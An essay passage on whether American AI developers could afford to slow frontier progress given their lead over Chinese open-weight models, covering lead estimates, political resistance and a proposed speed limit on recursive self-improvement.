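The current lead is too short to cover the slowdown Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, but the lead over the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, is between three and ten months. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would use up six months of it. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough.

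American developers probably have more room to slow down than the measured lag implies, though no one can say how much. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slower progress at the frontier would probably slow them too. The public measurements also leave out the leaders' unreleased models.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Even people who are open to one keep changing how large a lead they would require, and Qian got no clear answer when asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Qian suspects that the lead will never feel large enough while Americans believe that China is winning everywhere except the frontier, because slowing down would mean giving up their one remaining advantage. If Qian is right, exaggerating Chinese diffusion makes the frontier race harder to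 slow.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added a proposal for speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limits would restrain the loop that is supposed to make a lead compound, at least in the countries that enforced them. They needn't slow adoption, since hospitals and factories could go on learning to use existing models. If Ding is right about how long that takes, a country would lose very little from a year's slowdown at the frontier. It could lose a great deal if the lead does compound, unless its rivals slow down as well.
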